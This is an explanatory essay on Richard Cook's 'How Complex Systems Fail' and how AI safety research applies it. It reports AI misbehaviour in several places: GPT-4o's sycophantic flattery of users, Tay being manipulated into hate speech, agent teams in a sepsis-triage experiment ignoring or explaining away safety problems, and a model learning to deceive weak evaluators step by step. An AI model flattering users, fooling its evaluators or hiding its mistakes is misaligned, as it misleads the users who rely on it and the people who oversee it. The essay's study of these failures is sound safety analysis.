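# Richard Cook's "How Complex Systems Fail" and its use in AI safety

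## Richard Cook and the eighteen points of his essay

*How Complex Systems Fail* is a short essay that Richard I. Cook, an American anesthesiologist and safety researcher, wrote in 1998. In eighteen numbered points, Cook explains why hospitals, power plants and transport networks sometimes fail disastrously, and why they usually do not. He wrote it for people working on patient safety. Software engineers took it up about a decade later, and AI safety researchers now cite it too. The essay is about what safety researchers call sociotechnical systems, in which people, organizations, rules and machines together do a job. A hospital is one, and so is a web company if its engineers are counted along with its servers.

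Cook (1953–2022) worked in software before medicine. His colleagues David Woods, John Allspaw and Michael O'Connor describe his career in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022). He ran engineering calculations on punch cards at Control Data Corporation before deciding in 1980 to go to medical school. From 1987 he studied how physicians and their computers behave when something goes wrong in an operating room, and in 1988 he began a long collaboration with Woods, who worked on human error across several industries. In 1996 he founded the Cognitive Technologies Laboratory at the University of Chicago.

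In one case from 1992, an operating room team called Cook's group because a computerized infusion pump was delivering a drug while apparently switched off. By the time the researchers arrived, the anesthesia team had quickly diverted the drug into a garbage can. Cook spent the next 48 hours building an apparatus to reveal what the pump was doing behind its display, and the group found many faults in the pump's design.

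The essay began as something close to a handout, and Cook first fitted its four pages onto two pages of card stock for easy reference. It was an internal technical note of the Chicago laboratory, and no journal ever published it, as Psych Safety's *How Complex Systems Fail* points out. Allspaw, who ran the infrastructure of large websites, did much to spread it outside medicine. In a November 2009 blog post, Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), he called the essay required reading for his industry, though he doubted that Cook had ever had web infrastructure in mind. He then persuaded Cook to let him reprint it in the book *Web Operations*. In that chapter, Allspaw and Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2010), Allspaw recalls first thinking that Cook had written the piece specifically for people like him. Cook added new material on web systems for the reprint, according to a comment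 Allspaw left under Schneier on Security's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2013).

By 2012 the essay was making its way back to medicine through people in technology. *how complex systems fail* (2012), a post on the hospital-management blog Running Hospital, opens by thanking the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly for sending the essay. Cook returned to software around 2015 and later founded the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs with Allspaw and Woods.

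### How failures combine (points 1 to 6)

An invented accident illustrates the argument. A nurse on a surgical ward means to give a patient an antibiotic through an infusion pump. The pharmacy has recently changed supplier, and the antibiotic's new vial looks much like that of a strong sedative. Everyone on the ward knows that the pump returns to the previous patient's flow rate after a battery change. Two nurses have called in sick, so nobody is free to make the usual second check. Someone has switched off the low-oxygen alarm at this bed because a loose sensor had been setting it off all week. The nurse picks up the sedative, the pump delivers it at four times the intended rate, and the patient stops breathing. No alarm sounds, and the nurse comes back too late.

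None of these flaws had hurt anyone before. The look-alike vials had stood on the shelf for six weeks, and a second nurse had caught the mix-up twice. The pump had often jumped to the wrong rate, but it had been delivering this antibiotic, which did little harm when infused too fast. The ward had been short of staff on a dozen other nights, but nobody had reached for the wrong vial. The silent alarm had made no difference because every earlier patient in that bed had kept breathing. On the night of the accident, removing any one of the four flaws would have saved the patient. At the normal rate, for instance, the sedative would have acted slowly enough for the nurse to notice on the next round.

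Cook begins by saying that medicine, transport and power generation are dangerous by nature (point 1). A drug strong enough to sedate someone, for example, can also stop that person's breathing. Because failure can have severe consequences, people build up layers of protection over the years (point 2), so that one layer can stop what another misses. Engineers call this defense in depth. Cook's examples of layers include backup equipment, training, certification and work rules. Because the layers work, a catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine (point 3). Cook argues that each of these failures is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient.

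The four flaws on the ward are latent failures, flaws that do no visible harm until they combine with others. Every complex system has them (point 4). Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will matter. The mix of flaws also keeps changing, sometimes because people are trying to fix a problem. The pharmacy, for example, may have changed supplier to end a shortage. Complex systems therefore normally run in degraded mode (point 5), with some parts broken, and spare capacity and people's workarounds keep them going. Cook concludes that catastrophe is always just around the corner (point 6) and that nobody can eliminate the potential for it.

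*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example of a system running in degraded mode. At any time, NASA's Space Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with potential problems unresolved, compared with just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories. But NASA lost two Shuttles, so this example doesn't show whether systems with better safety records carry as many known flaws.

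Cook gives no numbers, but simple arithmetic shows why layers help and when they fail. Suppose each of the four flaws is present and active on one patient-night in twenty, independently of the rest. All four then coincide once in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000, patient-nights. Now suppose that a shortage of staff still occurs on one patient-night in twenty but raises the chance of each of the other three flaws to one in five, because hurried people grab the wrong vial, skip the check of the flow rate and silence alarms. All four now coincide once in 20 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 2,500, patient-nights, 64 times as often. In the Challenger disaster of 1986, one failure also made another more likely. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues, recounts in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the Shuttle's managers trusted a backup seal to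 hold if the primary seal failed in the cold, but the primary seal's failure led the backup to fail too.

The same paper contains a case that fits poorly with the wording of point 3. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious sensor signals, as expected. The software followed its specification by treating the signals as a landing and shutting down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines all met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. One can defend Cook's claim by counting the oversight as a latent failure. That is reasonable, but it stretches "failure" to cover anything that turns out to matter, which makes the claim that every catastrophe needs several failures less informative.

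### How people judge accidents afterward (points 7, 8 and 15)

A hospital review of the invented death would probably blame the nurse who picked up the wrong vial. Investigators call such a finding the root cause, the single event or fault to which they trace an accident. Cook denies that complex accidents have one (point 7). He would name four contributing factors, conditions that together made the accident possible, and he attributes the search for a single culprit to a social and cultural need for blame. Hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was, makes the problem worse (point 8). Silencing the alarm looks reckless to a reviewer who knows that the patient stopped breathing, but a nurse who had answered it thirty times that week for nothing took it for another false alarm.

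In point 15, Cook argues that remedies for "human error" after an accident usually block the last act in the chain that led to it. He thinks this achieves little, because the mixture of latent failures keeps shifting and the identical accident was already very unlikely to recur. The new rule or device also adds parts and connections to the system, which creates more room for latent failures. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and stopped the flow of coolant. Dulac and colleagues report that part of the core melted.

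However, Cook claims that remedies *usually* work out this way, and he gives no count. Leveson and colleagues list several remedies that make a system simpler, such as replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, or using plugs and sockets that fit together only the right way. They rank backups and add-on protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. On the invented ward, the pharmacy could stock the sedative only in a syringe that does not fit the pump, which would end the mix-up and add almost nothing that could break.

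### What practitioners do (points 9 to 13, and 17)

Cook calls people who operate a system directly, such as nurses, pilots and on-call engineers, "practitioners". They work at the "sharp end" of the system, under conditions set by managers and designers elsewhere. Practitioners must both keep up production and prevent accidents (point 9), but outsiders tend to notice only one of these jobs at a time. On a hospital ward, for example, managers ask why work is slow when nothing has gone wrong, then ask why nobody was more careful after a patient dies.

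Everything practitioners do is a gamble, because they act without knowing how it will turn out (point 10). The nurse on the short-staffed night could have waited to give the antibiotic until a colleague was free to check it, but an untreated infection can also kill. If the vial had been the right one, nobody would have called the decision a gamble. Hospitals rarely say how much delay they would accept for how much safety, and Cook suspects that this vagueness is often intentional. The person at the bedside has to settle the question by acting (point 11).

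Practitioners also adapt the system from moment to moment (point 12). They move vulnerable parts out of harm's way, concentrate people where they expect trouble, keep a way to retreat open, and watch for early signs that performance is slipping. On the ward this might mean putting the sickest patients in the beds nearest the nurses' station. Their collective skill keeps shifting as experts leave, trainees arrive and the technology changes (point 13). A ward has to use its best nurses for the hardest cases while also letting newer ones learn from those cases. Cook concludes that people continuously create safety (point 17), mostly through well-rehearsed routines and occasionally by inventing something new.

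This picture of front-line work needs a qualification. Leveson and colleagues accept that operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the circumstances. But they note that operators who ignored procedures have also frequently caused losses that would not otherwise have happened, and that the two cases can usually be told apart only in hindsight. They are criticizing a group of organizational researchers who want front-line workers to make the decisions in a crisis. They do not discuss Cook's essay, but their objection applies to it too.

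On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. This works because the sailor's authority is only to stop the landing, which is nearly always safe there. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway, which the pilot cannot see in advance. Adaptation by frontline workers, at what Cook calls the sharp end, is safest where the system is designed to tolerate it.

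### Change, whole systems and experience of failure (points 14, 16 and 18)

Suppose the hospital now buys a scanner that compares the barcode on each vial with the one on the patient's wristband. Look-alike vials no longer cause errors. But the scanner reads wristbands poorly under blankets, so nurses start keeping a sheet of spare barcodes at their station and scanning a whole round of drugs there. One evening someone prints the sheet with two patients' codes swapped, the scanner approves every item, and the two patients receive each other's drugs all night. The hospital has replaced a frequent small error with a rare large one, which Cook says new technology often does (point 14). Because the new kind of accident is rare, several other changes may occur before it happens, making the technology's contribution hard to see. This example is invented, but Cook did go on to study near misses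 and harms involving barcode systems for medication, among other technologies, as Adaptive Capacity Labs notes.

Allspaw agreed with point 14 but worried about how his colleagues would use it. In his Kitchen Soap commentary, he wrote that operations teams often treat the risk of change as a reason to refuse it, when they could work with developers to make each change less risky.

Cook argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single part (point 16). Philosophers and engineers call this an emergent property. Whether the scanner is safe depends on how nurses use it, so a hospital cannot simply buy safety. Finally, Cook says that running without failures requires experience with failure (point 18). People can keep a system within bounds only if they know where its performance begins to deteriorate, and they learn this by getting close to that point. A nurse who has seen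 the pump jump to the wrong rate will look for it next time. This advice suits work in which most failures are small and people can recover from them.

### What Cook shared with Perrow, Reason, Rasmussen and Woods

Cook names none of these four in the essay, though they share many of its ideas. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His summary of the meltdown, quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), was that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly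 affects others and leaves no time to step in. Cook uses Perrow's terms in point 15, when he warns that remedies increase "the coupling and complexity of the system". But Cook applies the idea more widely, to complex systems in general, and gives operators far more credit for the days without accidents.

Cook took the idea of latent failures, and the picture of an accident passing through gaps in successive defenses, from the British psychologist James Reason, or at least shares them with him. Reason's well-known image for such an accident is a row of Swiss cheese slices whose holes happen to line up. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied how organizations drift toward the limits of safe operation under everyday pressure. He traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate decisions about ship design, harbor design, cargo, passengers and schedules, made by people who could not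 see how their choices would interact. Cook's "boundaries of tolerable performance" in point 17 and "edge of the envelope" in point 18 are close to Rasmussen's thinking, and the two men later wrote a paper together. Of the four, Woods was the closest to Cook. They studied expertise at the sharp end together, and that work fed into the book *Behind Human Error* (1994), published four years before the essay.

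The essay condenses a body of research, and a reader cannot check it from the text alone. Cook presents no data and does not work through any accident. One of his two footnotes cites an anthropological study of the Huli people of Papua New Guinea and an unpublished dissertation, both on how societies construct the idea of cause. In the other he says that hindsight bias affects all human thinking about the past. When he writes "usually" or "often", he makes claims about frequency that would have to be measured. The eighteen points are best read as the considered generalizations of a very experienced observer, some supported by solid research elsewhere and some not.

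### Is catastrophe always possible?

Critics of this tradition have the most to say about point 6, although they nearly always criticize Perrow rather than Cook. The obvious evidence against it comes from what researchers call high-reliability organizations, which do hazardous work with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and other such operations, and credited their safety records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems and a high priority on safety. Leveson and colleagues added in 2009 that nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than sixty years, and that the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which guards submarines against flooding, had gone 45 years without losing a boat to a failure of hull integrity.

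These records are impressive, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If accidents happen at a constant average rate *r* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). If losses averaged one every fifteen years, the chance of 45 years without one would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. SUBSAFE's history on its own is therefore good evidence against a rate higher than one loss in fifteen years, but only weak evidence against a rate of one in forty. Knowledge of how the program works can justify more confidence than the accident count alone.

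Perrow's theory has more serious problems than the existence of a few safe organizations. It predicts more accidents where complexity and coupling are high, but Leveson and colleagues show that this prediction fails for whole industries. Perrow placed aircraft among the riskiest systems and mining and manufacturing well below them, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and mining has a high one. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred the complexity of some systems from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticizes the theory for covering only a very small class of accidents and defining its concepts badly. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), he went further and said that it fails to explain any real accident.

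Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that apparently no record can count against Perrow's theory. A system that has run safely for any length of time could still have an accident, and an analyst can draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given event does or does not qualify. The first problem applies equally to Cook's point 6, since "always possible" is compatible with any history.

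Defenders of Perrow's theory can reasonably reply that the organizations with the best records are safe because people took the danger seriously and changed the design. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors with limited handoffs between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In a passage from his book reproduced by How We Learn Reading Room (2022), Perrow himself credits better organization and technical fixes with reducing both complexity and coupling in air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, but they concede that the safety of such loosely coupled systems seems to support him. They also point out that carrier landings, a favorite example of high reliability, have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. Silvast and Kelman would go on teaching the theory even if it is a truism,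 because the people who build hazardous technology do not behave as though they accept it.

Cook has a further defense that Perrow lacks. He says in points 2, 3 and 17 that complex systems are successfully defended and that people make them safe every day, so he expects long stretches without an accident. But then point 6 doesn't help anyone decide which system to worry about. That decision requires the engineers' view that risk depends on particular design choices. One also needs their reminder that people can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

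Some critics have challenged Cook's own school, known as resilience engineering or the "New View" of safety. Hopkins finds it hard to see what resilience engineering adds to research on high-reliability organizations. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) questions the scientific basis of the New View. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson disputes how Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the school, describes conventional safety engineering. None of these is a critique of the eighteen points. In 2009, Leveson and her co-authors had listed Woods and Cook among the researchers who, like them, treat safety as a property of whole systems.

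Points 4 and 5 are the most testable parts of Cook's argument. If he is right, an observer who visits a well-run hospital on an uneventful day will find broken equipment, muted alarms and staff working around both. If observers kept finding well-run hospitals without such flaws, whether or not anyone had died there, an important part of his argument would be wrong.

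## How AI safety researchers cite the essay

AI safety researchers usually cite Cook for a single sentence and then build their own ideas on it. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 show how his ideas entered the field. Several other texts contain ideas similar to Cook's but don't cite him. Their ideas came from Leveson, Perrow, or John Gall, whose book *The Systems Bible* collects rules of thumb about how systems go wrong.

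### Hazard and human intervention (points 1 and 17)

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) propose a way to score the risks of an AI system before it fails. They cite Cook twice, first using his point 1 for the claim that complex systems are inherently hazardous. They add that any system will produce Perrow's "normal accidents" at a large enough scale.

Point 1 supports this only in part. Cook meant fields such as medicine, where the work itself can kill. A complex system that does harmless work need not be hazardous, and Williams and Yampolskiy's own scores reflect this. They estimated that a Roomba vacuum cleaner moving around a home could do at most $200 of damage. They later added a footnote because a similar robot had done more harm than they had thought possible. It had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics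 had to free the person.

They cite the essay a second time, for point 17, "People continuously create safety", when introducing four indicators of whether a person could step in before a malfunction becomes an accident. Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have an effect. Observability is how well operators can see what the system is doing, and human attention is how often they look. Correctability is how easily they can fix a problem once they find it. Observability and correctability are scored from 0 to 5, where 5 is best.

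One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into posting hate speech.

| Indicator | Score for Tay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | Tay wrote and posted its replies within seconds |
| Observability | 1 | Microsoft's engineers failed to notice the problem in time |
| Human attention | Minutes | Staff probably watched constantly but could not read every post |
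| Correctability | 2 | Microsoft shut Tay down for good, at no practical cost because it was only a demonstration |

Tay's correctability score looks wrong, because Williams and Yampolskiy define correctability as high when operators can turn the AI off without disrupting anything, and that was true of Tay. The observability score relies on the kind of hindsight Cook warns about in point 8, since they inferred it from the engineers having missed the hate speech. They handled hindsight better with HAL-9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They scored HAL once with knowledge of the plot and again as its makers would have seen it before the mission, and its "escape potential" dropped from level 2 to level 0.

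Point 17 does support the four indicators. If people keep a system safe by noticing trouble and adapting, it makes sense to ask whether the system gives them the time and information to do so. But the indicators cover only last-minute interventions. Much of what Cook's practitioners do comes earlier, such as reducing the exposure of vulnerable parts (point 12). For Tay, that could have meant a trial with a few hundred users.

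Williams and Yampolskiy instead recommend that a person check each tweet before Tay sends it. This would probably have worked for a small demonstration, but it quickly gets expensive as the number of tweets grows. If a chatbot posts one reply per second and a reviewer needs ten seconds to read each, the company needs ten people reading at all hours. Williams and Yampolskiy themselves warn that operators become less attentive as automation increases.

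### Contributing factors and the choice of research (point 7)

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Cook when they say that asking how various factors contributed to a failure is more fruitful than looking for its root cause. They also argue that, because accidents have many indirect causes, safety researchers should not have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. Good research may instead improve a background condition, such as the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams or the number of false alarms that operators face.

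Their running example is anomaly detection, software that flags unusual inputs or behavior. A researcher who halves its false alarms cannot name the accident this will prevent. Neither can someone who designs a better oxygen sensor for the invented ward in the previous section. A sensor that stayed in place would have saved the patient, because nobody would have switched off the alarm, but its designer could not have foreseen the look-alike vials.

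Still, point 7 supports only part of this argument. It concerns how to explain past accidents. It doesn't help anyone choose in advance which background conditions to improve, and Cook says in point 4 that this is hard to know. Researchers can claim that almost any project improves some condition that matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore add a test, not drawn from Cook, that can rule out some projects that point 7 could be used to justify. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both safety and the model's general capabilities, since a more capable model may be more dangerous. They show that researchers can make image classifiers better at detecting anomalies without making them much more accurate overall.

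Hendrycks and Mazeika also quantify an idea close to Cook's point 6, though they don't cite him for it. They say that no real system is perfectly reliable, but that engineers can keep adding "nines" of reliability. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes failure a tenth as likely. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, it also makes the average wait for one ten times as long. Engineers can use this measure, unlike point 6, to state how much a change has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

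Slightly earlier in 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had applied similar reasoning to the AI safety field as a whole, which they regarded as a complex system. They drew mostly on Gall, Perrow, La Porte and Leveson. They argued that because many factors interact, the field should spread its effort over many lines of research, as an investor spreads money over many assets, even if each researcher specializes. They thought the field had put too much effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They conceded that indirect research can drift from its original purpose, so researchers still need some account of how their work would help.

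One commenter called finance a poor analogy, because investors accept a lower average return to avoid large swings, while people working on AI safety want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The important question is then how much each additional researcher adds to a given line of work. The commenter still leaned toward a mixed portfolio, because trying several approaches helps the field learn which ones are promising.

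The commenter seems to have picked the right question, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten researchers give approach A a 30 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and ten more would raise it only to 35 percent. If the second ten work instead on an unrelated approach B, which has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. A mixed portfolio is better in this case, and the argument doesn't rely on an analogy with finance. But if each approach needs all twenty researchers to have any chance, splitting them up guarantees failure. A funder can't learn from Cook's essay which of these situations the field is in.

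Another commenter disputed the claim that "reductionism is not enough" for complex systems. Epidemiologists, for example, can predict the course of an outbreak from simple rules about how people infect each other, even though the outbreak is highly nonlinear. The correction is fair, since researchers can study a system through its parts as long as they also model how the parts interact. But it does little to weaken Cook's narrower claim that people can rarely tell beforehand which latent failures will matter.

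Hendrycks (2024) also lists the essay, along with Gall's book, as a source for the chapter on complex systems in his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. He writes that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects, which is close to Cook's points 14 and 15.

### Neural networks as complex systems

In *Complex systems are hard to control*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) cites Gall as well as Hendrycks and Woodside, but not Cook, although his title sounds like a reply to Cook's. Cook writes about systems full of people, whereas Steinhardt argues that a neural network is itself a complex adaptive system, whose many parts adjust to their environment and to each other.

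Steinhardt argues that simple attempts to control complex systems often backfire. For instance, a city that builds a highway to relieve congestion may attract so many new drivers that traffic gets worse. One of his lessons for AI is to train models under high-quality oversight from the start. If the first evaluators make many mistakes and better ones replace them gradually, a model could learn to fool the early ones and then improve its deception step by step.

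The main critical reply accused Steinhardt of circular reasoning, because people partly define complexity as difficulty in understanding a system. This is mostly wrong, because he defines complex adaptive systems by their interacting and adapting parts, which leaves open whether they are hard to control. The commenter was more persuasive in objecting that Steinhardt's examples mostly describe a single attempt at control. A central bank that sets interest rates too low can raise them again and learn from the result, which fits Cook's point 18, on experience with failure. The commenter also thought that Steinhardt had dismissed modularity, the division of a system into separate parts, too quickly. Steinhardt notes that the branches of the US government have extended their powers despite being separate, but he doesn't consider how much further they would have gone without that separation.

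### Safety as a property of the whole system (point 16)

Writers on AI often make Cook's point 16, that safety is a property of whole systems, but rarely credit him. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Cook on contributing factors but attribute the point about safety to Leveson.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things). They rely on Leveson, Perrow and Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger disaster, and do not cite Cook. They argue that high benchmark scores, resistance to attack and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) are properties of components. In their view, responsible developers need these properties, but having them does not establish that a system is safe.

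One of their cases is a model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

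Kroll and colleagues look for remedies in how organizations work. They praise the "error budgets" that Google and other technology companies use, which set in advance how much failure a service may have before its engineers delay new features. These budgets address Cook's complaint in point 11 that organizations leave the trade-off between production and safety vague. But Kroll and colleagues don't fully endorse Cook's picture. They think safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model, which resembles his points 2 to 4, because the model treats failures as random.

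Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, and mention neither Cook nor Leveson. They focus mainly on misuse. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other message asking someone to open a link before a deadline. The harmful part is the website behind the link, which isn't shown to the model writing the email. To stop phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer defenses outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

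This argument depends on the model lacking information, not on safety being an emergent property, so it is weaker when the model has more context. An AI agent that both writes the email and builds the fake login page has the evidence it needs to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that they do not consider work on aligning models useless.

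### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) came close to testing point 16. They gave the same job to either one AI agent or a team of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if nobody else was treated,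 so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

The researchers ran each setup about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

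Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished software was safe. When they noticed a problem outside their own assignment, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The researchers point out that keeping to an assignment is often sensible, because an agent that takes too much initiative can also cause harm.

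Several obvious remedies did not reliably work on the sepsis task, including having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped with most of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought the teams back into the single agents' range, which included single agents whose instructions stressed safety, so the remedy did more than add a reminder to be careful.

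These results support point 16, because the same model produced safer or more dangerous software depending on how the researchers organized the work. But the experiment used models from only one company, and it took the single agent's choice as the standard, even though catching more sepsis cases also meant spending more money. The component also matters a lot, since changing the model in the same kind of team, on the same task, moved the gap from 1 point to 59.

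### The case for work on the model itself

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, name the two sides of this debate. Safety engineers traditionally work "downstream", assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds. Researchers who study the most advanced AI models more often work "upstream", on dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

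In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either kind is unhelpful. Cook's point 16 is compatible with this, because if safety depends on how parts interact, it depends partly on what the parts are like. For example, a nurse who falsifies charts weakens every safeguard that relies on those charts, even though hiring honest nurses is not enough to make a hospital safe.

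The same applies to the safety lead in the sepsis experiment. Appointing one presumably helped because the model given the job tried to catch sepsis cases. A model that did not aim to keep patients alive could hold the same position and change nothing. Similarly, a model that hides its mistakes lowers the observability that Williams and Yampolskiy measure, and adding human reviewers may not restore it.

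Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" on the grounds that risk arises from interactions within particular systems. A tendency to evade human control could cause trouble in thousands of systems that have little else in common, and a developer who removed it in training would make all of them safer. Phishing is different because an email scanner also stops messages that human scammers write themselves, which no change to a model can do.

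## A faulty ChatGPT update examined with Cook's points

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default AI model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. Neither cites Cook, so the comparison with his points comes from outside OpenAI.

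OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

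### How small changes combined (points 2 to 4)

OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each response. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

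An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest criticism 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the criticism scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. The flattering reply scores higher once users' ratings count for more than a third. Raising their share by ten percentage points leaves the criticism ahead, but a second such change brings the share to 40 percent, and the flattering reply then leads by 7.2 to 6.8.

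This is the pattern Cook describes in point 3, but the evidence that it happened here is incomplete. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". It also says that each had looked beneficial individually, but it had no launch test for sycophancy, so one change could have caused the problem alone without anyone noticing. Unlike hospitals, software developers can investigate this by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and checking which versions are still sycophantic. OpenAI reports no such experiment.

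The company did have several layers of defense, as Cook would expect (point 2).

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long hands-on conversations with the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
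| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |

Only the expert testers were in a good position to catch flattery. The A/B test was especially weak against it because OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the test. Cook's account of layered defenses is useful here because it prompts an investigator to ask how many of the four checks could have stopped this fault.

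The missing sycophancy test was a latent failure (point 4). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had described the danger in 2021 and that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

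### The decision to launch (points 9 to 11)

OpenAI had built many versions of the update and tested a handful of them on users. The favorite, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return each day, a measure that had become important to the company. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the misgivings of some experts. It launched HH because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

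Cook's point 9, on the conflict between production and safety, fits OpenAI, but it is already obvious that a company under commercial pressure may launch too soon. Point 11, on ambiguity, is more useful. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but OpenAI had no comparable rule for a model whose personality seemed wrong, so whoever decided whether to launch also had to decide how much weight to give an expert's unease.

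Cook's idea of the "sharp end" fits this case less well. His practitioners work under conditions that managers set, whereas the people who approved HH belonged to the organization that chose the measures of success. The testers were closer to his nurses and pilots. They apparently could not stop the launch on their own, unlike the sailor on an aircraft carrier who may call off a landing.

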